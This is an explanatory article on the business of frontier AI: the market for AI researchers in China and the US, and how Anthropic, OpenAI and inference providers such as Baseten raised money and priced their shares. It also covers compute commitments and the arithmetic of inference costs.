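Chinese researchers use the word "recipe" for the knowledge that rivals pay for. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* explains that a recipe covers the size of a model, the proportions of different data, the order of the training stages and the many small tricks that make a run succeed. Much of this knowledge comes from failures, which are expensive to repeat. A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in compute, or more than 100 million (about $14 million).

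Suppose a lab is choosing among five mixes of code, scientific text and ordinary web text to train on, and each mix costs $3 million to test. A new employee who saw four of them fail at her last job can save the lab $12 million in her first week, from memory alone. The saving is less certain if the two labs use different model designs or train at different scales, because a mix that fails for one may work for the other.

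Training recipes also lose value as methods improve. If training methods improve sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a six-month-old recipe needs about 2.4 times as much compute as the newest one for the same result. The older recipe still helps a company that is a year behind, but it does little for one that is level with the leaders. Hiring therefore tends to shorten the leaders' advantage, so a lab that slowed down alone could expect its rivals to catch up sooner.

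华尔街见闻 gives two examples of researchers taking recipes to a new employer. Zhou Chang, who had led work at Alibaba on pretraining models that handle images as well as text, joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2024 for more than 10 million yuan a year. According to the article, he made rapid progress there that became the basis of ByteDance's video generator, Seedance. Cheng Ye'an moved from Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, to Moonshot, where he worked on autonomous coding, one of Zhipu's strengths. But both new employers also had their own chips, data and staff, and some of the people who tell such stories are recruiters, who profit from high pay. The founders of Thinking Machines knew as much about OpenAI's methods as anyone, yet seventeen months after the launch their first model was behind the leaders. A recipe evidently saves time, but a company still needs chips and months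 of work to use it.

### The Chinese market

One recruiter quoted in the article estimates that 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining. A ByteDance recruiter remembers a list of a few hundred core researchers in 2024. Pay has risen accordingly, including for people below the top tier.

| Group | Yearly package | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Leading figures on model teams | over 100 million yuan (about $14 million) | a few at each company |
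| Well-known specialists | over 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) | 10 to 20 at each large company |
| Most sought-after new graduates | 5 million yuan or more (about $700,000) | dozens at each company |
| Ordinary model researchers | 2 million to 3 million yuan (about $300,000 to $400,000) | the largest group |

These figures come from recruiters and employees, and other reporting gives a lower maximum. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports packages of up to 20 million yuan for elite specialists. Both accounts report that pay rose quickly. An ordinary researcher who would have accepted a little over 1 million yuan in 2025 wanted more than 2 million a year later.

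ByteDance lost nearly 70 specialists from Seed, its main model team, in about a year, and some 30 of them joined Tencent. Without the size of the team, we can't calculate the rate of loss. ByteDance has responded with bonuses and special shares tied to its AI business. It also keeps two teams of similar ability in the most important research areas, so that one can carry on if a rival hires the other. Someone at another large company described a more aggressive tactic to 36Kr, the Chinese news site whose report 华尔街见闻 republished. His firm lists a competitor's ten most important researchers and tries to hire each one. If any refuse, it encourages them to found startups and helps them find investors, which also weakens the competitor.

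DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's strongest developers, have largely avoided high turnover. A recruiter told Tech Planet, ChinaTechNews's source, that core staff rarely leave DeepSeek and that Moonshot is also much steadier than the big firms. 36Kr reports that many young researchers care more about helping to train a leading model than about immediate cash, and that this draws them to startups with small, flat organizations. High turnover is therefore not inevitable for a lab with fewer resources than its rivals, though one recruiter's impression is weak evidence of how DeepSeek and Moonshot avoid it.

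### What the law allows

A non-compete agreement is a promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving. California has made nearly all such agreements void since 1872, under what is now section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to make an exception for narrow ones, and since 2024 the ban has covered agreements that employees signed in other states. The main exception is for people who sell a business, so a company that buys a startup outright can have the selling founders promise not to compete.

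An employer can protect its trade secrets, which are information that has value because others don't know it and that the employer has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A data mix can qualify, as can the knowledge that a costly method fails, but an employee's general skill does not. Misuse of a trade secret can be hard to prove. Copying files usually leaves a trace, but if a researcher merely advises her new colleagues against an experiment, her old employer will probably never find out. California courts also refuse to assume that she will inevitably use what she knows, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 bars judges from blocking a new job merely because of what someone knows.

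Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI tests how far these rules apply to recruitment. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Hiring them was lawful in itself, but the suit alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to extract confidential information from people it was considering hiring. The Chinese reporting similarly describes candidates telling interviewers how their current teams work, and calls interviews the most frequent source of technical leaks. A court can punish such leaks if someone can prove them, but only after the information is out.

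Researchers also leave for rivals in places that allow non-competes, so California's rule doesn't explain all this movement. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior technical staff if the employer pays compensation, yet dozens of ByteDance's specialists still went to its direct rivals. Enforceable agreements may slow such moves, but they evidently don't stop them when the pay is this high.

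### Why researchers move

Money is a major reason researchers leave. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". The timing of an offer matters as well as its size, because shares in OpenAI or Anthropic are worth most to someone who receives them before a public offering. Employees of a young startup may wait years to sell theirs.

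Compute matters too, although a small lab is not always worse off. It has few customers to serve, so it can use nearly all its chips for research, but it may struggle to get enough of them because Nvidia gives priority to its largest buyers. Google lost two of its best-known scientists in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind modern language models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structures of proteins, went to Anthropic. Google has plenty of money and chips, so they were more likely drawn by the work itself or a stake in a company about to go public.

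Researchers also want influence over what a lab builds, as the argument about Zoph's authority shows. Tencent has recruited researchers from Silicon Valley by putting them in charge of whole teams. It is harder to tell how much a lab's mission matters to researchers, because few people say they are leaving for the money, though some have resigned over safety. A source told Axios that Amodei has worried that new recruits come to Anthropic for the pay.

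Axios reports that some researchers worry AI will eventually take over much of their work and want to be paid while their skills are still scarce.

Routine work is already changing. 孙 describes a demonstration by Thinking Machines in which Inkling 2 Small prepared data, compared training methods and fine-tuned another model in a little over four hours, for $426. The fine-tuned model was small, and this task is much easier than choosing the experiments for a frontier training run, so the demonstration supports only part of the fear. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, expects spending on the company's coding assistant, Codex, to soon match what it spends on hiring researchers, The Information reports.

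None of this has yet lowered pay. As long as AI tools still need someone to direct them, they may even make the best researchers more valuable. But a researcher who thinks her advantage might disappear has reason to take money sooner. If she sees a 25 percent chance each year that it will, $200 million three years from now is worth about $84 million to her, so a firm offer of $100 million today is better.

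## How Anthropic and OpenAI raised their money

Investors have paid or promised OpenAI and Anthropic more than $300 billion since early 2025, and the prices they pay determine the value of the shares that attract researchers to both companies. For most of that time OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, raised the larger sums. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It raised $124 million that year and $580 million the next, most of it from people and companies connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and then billions from Amazon and Google in 2023 and 2024. In 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI. By December its shares were trading on the Nasdaq, while OpenAI was still trying to complete a private funding round.

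### The same slice at a higher price

The table lists each company's main share sales since the start of 2025. The last column gives the fraction of the company that the new investors received.

| Date | Company | Raised | Valuation | Part sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
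| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI (first part of a round) | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | 0.9% |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (public offering) | $81.3 billion | $1.5 trillion | 5.4% |

Anthropic sold between 5 and 8 percent of the company in each of these funding rounds. The stake it sold for $65 billion in May 2026 would have raised about $4 billion at its March 2025 valuation. A lab whose valuation rises this fast can pay for much larger training runs without its founders and employees giving up much more of the company.

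Anthropic's valuation rose mainly because its revenue did. Investors paid about 20 times the company's annualized revenue for the quarter in February 2026 and about 21 times in May. The public offering in November was priced at 22 times the annualized revenue of the latest reported quarter. Investors paid these multiples on the assumption that revenue would grow rapidly, so Anthropic had more growth to deliver after each round.

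### What the prospectus shows

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26 and amended it on November 2 to add third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. But it also reports an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

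Anthropic blames the loss mainly on two costs. It spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and it took a $2 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches employees' donations. If multi-year contracts had supplied the same compute for $3.5 billion, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of more than $900 million. This is a strong reason to sign long contracts, even though they are harder to get out of.

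The net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, and most of it came from convertible notes. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may convert the loan into 10 million shares, then worth $100 each. If the shares rise to $300 by the end of the quarter, the investor's claim is worth $3 billion, and the company records the $2 billion increase as a loss. No cash leaves the company. The other shareholders bear the cost, because they will own a smaller part of the company once the loan becomes shares.

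Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge of this kind, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Its operating loss for the same period, about $1.3 billion, is a much better guide to how the business was doing. Amazon, which made its early investments in Anthropic through convertible notes, records the corresponding gains. Its profit for the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic.

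Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million, which may be a sign of competition from cheaper models. Still, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in three months, a pace that hardly any company of its size has matched.

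### Staff and cash

The accounts also suggest that Anthropic's stock-based pay was about $1.1 billion in the third quarter. Nolan gives an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent for the quarter, which leaves out stock-based pay and the donation charge. That is a profit of about $2.5 billion, or $3.1 billion better than the official result. The donation charge accounts for $2 billion of the difference, and stock-based pay accounts for the rest.

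*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the past year, slightly below Nvidia's $7.2 million. If revenue rose in every quarter, that implies a staff of between 5,200 and 5,800. Stock-based pay then comes to about $200,000 per employee in three months, an annual rate of $800,000. The true figure may be higher, because private companies often grant shares that employees receive only after a listing, and don't record the expense until then. Even so, Anthropic's equity pay was less than a quarter of its spending on short-term compute alone, which supports Zuckerberg's view that researchers are cheap compared with chips.

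Anthropic has spent little of the money it raised. At the end of June it held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, about $10 billion less than it had raised in total. Some investors told Fried that this showed financial discipline. It also reflects timing, since Anthropic raised $95 billion of the total in February and May and had little time to spend it. By the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line.

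### The public offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 under the symbol ANT. The company and existing shareholders raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That beat the $75 billion IPO record SpaceX set in June. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, and AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports that investors bought despite fears of an AI bubble.

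The shares opened at $111.50 and fell to about $95 by the afternoon. On December 3 they reached $122.14, which valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gives a lower valuation of $1.57 trillion for the same day. That implies about 13 billion shares, whereas the offering price implies about 18 billion. The lower figure probably omits some classes of shares.

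At $122.14 each, the shares sold in the offering were worth almost $120 billion, so in hindsight the sellers could have asked for nearly $40 billion more. The rise also left Anthropic valued at $2.2 trillion, about 32 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, compared with 20 to 22 times in its earlier share sales.

### Who controls Anthropic

Buyers of these shares have a claim to part of Anthropic's profits but very little control over the company. Anthropic splits votes and profits among five classes of stock.

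| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including on the other directors | No |
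| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to help Anthropic balance profit against its public mission. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and are supposed to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. The founders do not have complete control, because the trust chooses most of the directors, and directors can replace a chief executive. But the founders can outvote all the public shareholders combined in any general vote.

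An investor who thought Anthropic was moving too slowly could therefore not remove its managers. This protects a decision to hold back a model better than an ordinary company's structure would, but shareholders who wanted more caution would also have to persuade the founders or the trustees. Class N shares carry no vote, which limits the influence of business partners that hold them, such as cloud companies. None of the share classes protects Anthropic from investors who sell their shares or from suppliers it has contracts with.

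### OpenAI's harder autumn

OpenAI's March 2026 round totaled $122 billion, nearly twice as much as Anthropic's biggest private round. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank had pledged $110 billion of it in February. Amazon made $35 billion of its $50 billion pledge conditional, so OpenAI did not receive all the money at once.

Six months later, in September, OpenAI went back to investors after postponing its public offering, seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. A sell-off in AI stocks then made investors more cautious. By late October OpenAI had cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue leading the round (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). People close to the deal called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing. Within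 a week OpenAI also lowered its fundraising target to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

OpenAI had received about $11 billion by November 6. 金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, names Coatue and the fund manager T. Rowe Price among the first to pay. OpenAI was also working with banks to sell shares to wealthy individuals and ordinary savers. That effort seems to have gone badly. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026), one financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy clients were interested and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

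By the start of December, OpenAI had given investors more time to commit, and the Financial Times still put the total at about $11 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites a November 12 CNBC report of $15 billion, a figure that may have included promises as well as payments. OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027.

This is an odd failure, since $1.25 trillion is 47 percent more than the company was worth in March. But the timing hurt OpenAI. An investor who wanted to own part of a frontier lab could soon buy Anthropic shares instead, see the company's full accounts, and sell on any trading day. A buyer of OpenAI's shares had to wait for a listing that the company had already postponed once. The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) repeats the Financial Times's argument, from a December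 1 report, that Anthropic's offering had also made investors warier because it valued the company well below the $2 trillion first expected. Two days after that report, Anthropic's market value had passed $2 trillion, so this explanation may not hold for long.

OpenAI's losses are probably a better explanation. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) puts its operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. If that refers to the third quarter, OpenAI lost about $13.6 billion in three months, and a $20 billion round would cover such losses for less than five months. The ratio is less exact than it looks, because Anthropic's loss was close to zero and a small change in it would change the ratio a lot. OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus that would settle the matter.

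### Investors who are also suppliers

Much of the money in these rounds came from companies that sell compute to the labs. In supplier financing, a chip or cloud company invests in a lab, and the lab agrees to buy chips or computing capacity from it. Amazon and Nvidia together pledged $80 billion of OpenAI's March round, about two-thirds of the total. At the same time, OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over eight years.

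A smaller deal is easier to follow. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which would run on Nvidia's chips. The money moves in a triangle:

1. Nvidia and Microsoft pay Anthropic up to $15 billion and receive shares.
2. Anthropic pays Microsoft $30 billion over several years for computing capacity.
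3. Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia to provide that capacity.

If $18 billion of the $30 billion pays for Nvidia's hardware, Nvidia would have invested $10 billion, sold $18 billion of hardware and kept its shares in Anthropic. Microsoft would have invested $5 billion and received $30 billion, from which it would have to pay for chips, buildings and power. Anthropic would have received half the price of its computing capacity in advance and would have to earn or raise the rest.

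On a favorable reading, the three companies are sharing a risk that each would find hard to bear alone. Anthropic needs the chips before it has the customers who will pay for them, and a bank would hesitate to lend against future revenue. Nvidia and Microsoft know more about demand for compute than most lenders do. As shareholders, they lose money if Anthropic fails and gain if it succeeds. They invested part of their money at the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. At the November offering price, those shares were worth roughly three and a half times as much, even after Anthropic had issued new ones.

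Critics see such deals as a seller lending its customer the money to buy its products. In the example, Nvidia's own investment helps pay for the $18 billion increase in its sales. Other investors may take those sales as proof of demand and value both companies more highly, which makes the next deal easier to finance. If the lab then fails, its suppliers lose both a customer and an investment. Similarly, around 2000, the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent young telephone companies money to buy their equipment. Many of the borrowers went bankrupt, and the lenders lost both the loans and the orders.

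The two readings differ over whether customers outside the circle will eventually pay for the computing. Many of Anthropic's customers already do. More than 11,900 of them spent at least $100,000 each over the past year, and about 250 spent more than $10 million. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in one quarter exceeds everything that Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest. Nearly half its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the buyers were other businesses, and the three companies took a fee on the sales.

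The charge of inflated demand looks weak for the computing Anthropic has used so far. It is harder to dismiss for OpenAI, which raised most of its largest round from suppliers and is reportedly losing far more money than Anthropic. Demand from either company's current customers does not establish that there will be enough demand for all the capacity the labs have ordered for the 2030s.

Supplier financing also ties competitors together, so Anthropic's growth helps pay for rival labs. Google invests in Anthropic, sells it compute, resells its models and trains competing ones. SpaceX, whose AI arm competes with Anthropic, expects to receive up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic through 2029, with payments rising to $3.1 billion a month.

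### Thirteen years of revenue

By the time of its November amendment, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Google's cloud accounts for about $121.3 billion of that. At $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, so

$895 billion ÷ $68 billion per year ≈ 13 years

The company would need thirteen years to earn that much at its present rate, even if it spent nothing.

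This comparison is misleading because the payments are spread over about two decades, and the revenue figure was out of date almost as soon as Anthropic reported it. Even if revenue grew by only 10 percent a quarter, Anthropic would take in $895 billion in about four and a half years, not thirteen. At 20 percent it would take a little over three years, and at the third quarter's 47 percent, less than two. The 47 percent rate is unlikely to last, since another two years of it would bring annual revenue to nearly $1.5 trillion.

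The timing of the payments matters more than their total. AP reports that Anthropic must pay $70 billion within twelve months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The remaining $825 billion averages about $43 billion a year over nineteen years, but the payments will probably be uneven because new data centers open in stages and some contracts end long before others.

If payments peak at $150 billion in 2030 and Anthropic can spend 60 percent of its revenue on compute, it would need $250 billion of revenue that year, or growth of about 38 percent a year for four years. That looks easy, since Anthropic recently grew more than that in a single quarter. If growth stopped when revenue reached $150 billion, Anthropic could spend only $90 billion of it on compute and would have to find another $60 billion elsewhere in that year alone.

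Some commitments are also less binding than they look. Anthropic and SpaceX can each cancel their contract with 90 days' notice, so at the highest monthly rate only about $9 billion of it is binding at any time. If the $895 billion includes the whole contract, Anthropic could cancel more than $110 billion of that total. In November 2025, Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but a few months later the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030.

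### Why fixed payments push a lab to grow

Anthropic's computing bills are largely fixed, but its customers can leave, a mismatch Kahn warned about. The computing contracts include minimum payments regardless of how much capacity Anthropic uses, Fried notes, and the five largest customers bring in about a quarter of revenue. If sales fell by 20 percent, from $68 billion a year to $54 billion, the $70 billion due over the next twelve months would hardly change.

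Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that a typical group of existing customers now spends about nine times what it did a year ago. Customers who increased their spending that quickly could also cut it quickly if a cheaper or better rival appeared. Tomasz Tunguz of the investment firm Theory Ventures argues against a very high valuation partly because customer loyalty isn't guaranteed.

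A company in this position has reasons to put off anything that reduces sales. Anthropic reported that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. That comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, more than its whole operating loss for the period. Outside experts suspect that many of these customers were copying Anthropic's models by asking huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Anthropic may be trying hard to find and block them, but each customer it blocks slightly reduces the revenue it has to pay for its contracts.

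Delaying a new model has a similar cost. If Anthropic released nothing better for a year and its revenue stayed at $68 billion, it would be about $17 billion short after paying $70 billion for compute and infrastructure and perhaps $15 billion in cash for everything else. The $146.6 billion it had available in September would cover that shortfall for more than eight years, if later payments stayed the same. The money Anthropic raised to grow faster therefore makes a one-year delay affordable.

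The share price would suffer much more. Investors in early December were paying about 32 times annualized revenue because they expected growth. If they paid 10 times revenue for a company that had stopped growing, Anthropic would be worth $680 billion, or about $38 a share, less than half the offering price. Public shareholders could not remove the founders for this, but employees' shares would lose most of their value, making it easier for rivals to hire them. It would also cost Anthropic more to raise money for the payments due later.

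The effect would probably be milder if every leading lab slowed together, as Amodei proposes, because customers and researchers would have less reason to leave. Investors would still have to accept slower growth across the industry. Using research chips to serve customers instead, as Dean and Larsen suggest, might recover some of the lost growth.

Anthropic's managers chose these obligations. If they expected to slow down in two years, they would have reason to sign fewer long contracts now. In the week between the two versions of the prospectus, the company's commitment to Google's cloud rose by another $6.8 billion.

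## Baseten and the companies that run other people's models

Some of the customers that Anthropic and OpenAI are counting on have begun moving part of their work to open-weight models. Most of them don't want to run the chips themselves, so they pay an inference provider to do it. Tuhin Srivastava and three co-founders started one of these providers, Baseten, in 2019. In December 2026 it had the highest valuation among them, at up to $30 billion, about 36 times its valuation in February 2025.

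### What an inference provider sells

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but building a product on one takes a lot of engineering. A company has to rent chips, link them together, install the software that runs the model, and add capacity when traffic rises. Deutscher (2026), in *AI inference provider Baseten reportedly raising $1.5B in funding*, describes Baseten's product as a platform that automates this work. The platform runs several dozen open-weight models as well as customers' own, and Baseten also trains models further on customers' data. Baseten (2026) reports that it was running 87 clusters of chips across 18 clouds in June. If one cloud breaks down or runs short of chips, the software sends requests to another.

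Customers pay either for chip time or by the token, a fragment of text such as a short word, according to the research firm Sacra. Paying by the token suits a company with irregular traffic. If the company rents its own chip and keeps it busy only a tenth of the time, each token costs ten times what it would on a fully busy chip. A provider can fill the rest of the chip's time with other customers' requests, charge the company far less, and still make a profit. This works less well when every customer is busiest during the same office hours.

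### How providers make inference cheaper

A provider that rents chips by the hour and sells tokens has this basic cost:

cost per million tokens = hourly rent ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

A chip that costs $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second makes them for $0.83 per million. At 4,000 tokens a second, the cost falls to $0.21 per million. Providers use several methods to raise that speed.

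A model handles each request in two stages. It first reads the prompt, and because the whole prompt is available from the start, the chip can process many tokens at once and keep its arithmetic units busy. The model then writes the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to move the model's weights from memory to the arithmetic units, so those units are idle most of the time.

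If a 70-gigabyte model runs on a chip that can read 3,500 gigabytes a second, each token takes a fiftieth of a second to generate. A chip serving one user therefore produces 50 tokens a second, or 180,000 an hour, at a cost of $16.67 per million tokens.

Even that speed depends on storing earlier work. For each token it reads or writes, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant and takes information from their values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the answer grows, so the chip keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. For a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the cache reduces the number of tokens the model processes from about 1.1 million to about 2,500, because the model doesn't have to process the whole text again at each step.

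Batching saves the most money. The chip reads the model's numbers once and uses them to produce the next token in many conversations. With twenty conversations in a batch, the imaginary chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, although each user still gets only 50. The caches limit the size of a batch. If a cache takes 0.2 megabytes per token, twenty conversations of 10,000 tokens fill 40 gigabytes. The chip then reads 110 gigabytes at each step, and its output drops to about 640 tokens a second. Managing these caches well is therefore valuable. Deutscher notes that one of Baseten's main software modules manages them for models that use only part of their network for each token.

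Providers can also round the model's numbers. Developers often publish them with 16 binary digits each, and rounding them to 8 digits halves the data the chip has to read. The imaginary chip's output then doubles to 2,000 tokens a second. Rounding can make answers slightly worse, so a careful provider tests the rounded model before selling it.

The last method uses a small, fast model to draft for the large one. The small model guesses the next three tokens, and the large model checks all three in a single step, much as it reads a prompt. It accepts the guesses up to the first mistake and supplies the next token itself. If each guess has a 70 percent chance of being right when the ones before it were, the average step yields

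1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ ≈ 2.5 tokens

If drafting and checking make each step 25 percent longer, the net result is double the output. The large model accepts or replaces every token, so the answer's quality doesn't suffer. Baseten's software for dense models, which use their whole network for each token, relies on lookahead decoding, a related technique that produces guesses without a second model.

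| Methods in use | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache only | 50 | $16.67 |
| Plus batches of twenty | 1,000 | $0.83 |
| Plus 8-digit numbers | 2,000 | $0.42 |
| Plus a draft model | 4,000 | $0.21 |

Real gains don't multiply this neatly. A large batch already keeps the arithmetic units fairly busy, so they have less spare capacity for checking guesses. The table also leaves out the time for reading prompts and caches, and it assumes the chip is never idle. If the chip is busy only half the time, every cost in the table doubles.

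Actual prices can be even lower. Fireworks' *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR* reports annualized revenue of over $1 billion and more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which works out to about 7 cents per million tokens. Many of those tokens were probably in prompts, which cost much less per token than answers, and many of the models were probably small.

### From $825 million to $30 billion

Baseten raised money five times in 22 months.

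| Date | Raised | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $75 million | $825 million | IVP, Spark Capital |
| September 2025 | $150 million | $2.15 billion | BOND |
| January 2026 | $300 million | $5 billion | IVP, CapitalG |
| June 2026 | $1.5 billion | $11 billion and $13 billion | Altimeter, Conviction, Spark Capital |
| December 2026 | $3 billion | $26 billion and $30 billion | Sands Capital, Altimeter |

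Several early investors bought more shares as the price rose. Suppliers invested too. Nvidia reportedly provided half of the January round, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI inference startup Baseten hits $5B valuation in $300M round* (2026), and another investor, CapitalG, is a fund owned by Google's parent company.

The valuation followed a steep rise in revenue. Sacra estimates that Baseten's annualized revenue tripled from $200 million in December 2025 to $600 million in March 2026. Renbarger and Weber relay a similar jump and link it to one strong month. Annualizing a single month can exaggerate growth, but the increase lasted. In *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation*, Faisal (2026) reports that annualized revenue tripled again between the June and December rounds. If it was still about $600 million in June, it had reached about $1.8 billion by the December round.

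On these figures, investors valued Baseten at about 25 times its annualized revenue in January, at most 22 times in June and at most 17 times in December. Like Anthropic's, Baseten's valuation therefore rose because its revenue did.

Baseten's *Announcing our Series F* reports that revenue grew 20-fold over the year to June while inference volume grew 40-fold, so Baseten earned half as much per unit of inference. The drop could be harmless if the software became twice as efficient or customers switched to smaller models. It could also mean that competition was forcing prices down.

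### Two prices in one round

In both June and December, some investors bought Baseten shares at a higher price than others did in the same round. Dina (2026), in *Baseten raises $1.5bn at up to $13bn for AI inference*, calls this a tactic that several AI startups have used to lift the headline valuation. Suppose that in December investors put in $2.7 billion at the $26 billion valuation and only $300 million at the $30 billion one. The average valuation would be

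$3 billion ÷ ($2.7 billion ÷ $26 billion + $0.3 billion ÷ $30 billion) ≈ $26.4 billion

With an even split, it would be $27.9 billion. Either way, Baseten could announce a $30 billion valuation.

The investors who paid the lower price can then value their shares at the higher one and report a 15 percent gain to their own backers. Venture firms have been using such rounds to push up AI valuations, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round* (Dina, 2026). A high headline valuation also helps a startup recruit, because it makes equity pay look more valuable. A candidate weighing an offer from such a company would be wise to value the equity at the lower price.

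A more innocent explanation is that Baseten may have agreed a price with its first investors and charged later ones more once the round was popular. In late May, The Information reported that Baseten was looking for up to $1 billion at an $11 billion valuation. Four weeks later, Baseten announced $1.5 billion, part of it at $13 billion.

### Baseten's closest competitors

Baseten's main competitors have also raised large sums. Fireworks AI runs and customizes models for companies such as Uber and Shopify. Together AI runs open-weight models as part of a broader cloud business. Modal runs models and also provides infrastructure for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. fal specializes in image, video and audio models.

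| Company | Latest closed round | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten | $3 billion, December 2026 | $26 billion and $30 billion | about $1.8 billion (inferred) | 14 to 17 |
| Fireworks | $1.5 billion, July 2026 | $17.5 billion | over $1 billion (July) | up to 17.5 |
| Fireworks, in talks | none yet (October 2026) | $30 billion to $40 billion | over $1 billion (July) | up to 30 to 40 |
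| Together AI | $800 million, July 2026 | $8.3 billion | about $1 billion (February) | 8 |
| Modal | $750 million, October 2026 | $15.75 billion | over $300 million (May) | up to 52 |
| fal | $1.3 billion, October 2026 | $16 billion | $800 million (earlier in 2026) | 20 |

The revenue figures vary in quality. Fireworks and Modal published theirs, while fal's comes from an unnamed person cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *AI inference startup Fal doubles its value to $16B*, and Together AI's is an estimate in Sacra's *Together AI*. Together AI itself reports more than $1 billion in annual bookings, which are signed contracts that may take time to become revenue.

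Modal's ratio looks extreme mainly because its revenue figure is five months older than its valuation. Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026) reports that investors valued Modal at $4.65 billion in May, or about 15 times its revenue at the time. The ratio would still have been 15 in October only if Modal's annualized revenue had passed $1 billion by then. That would be very fast growth, but Baseten's revenue tripled in about three months. Together AI's ratio may be low because its cloud business rents out chips, which usually earns a lower margin than selling software.

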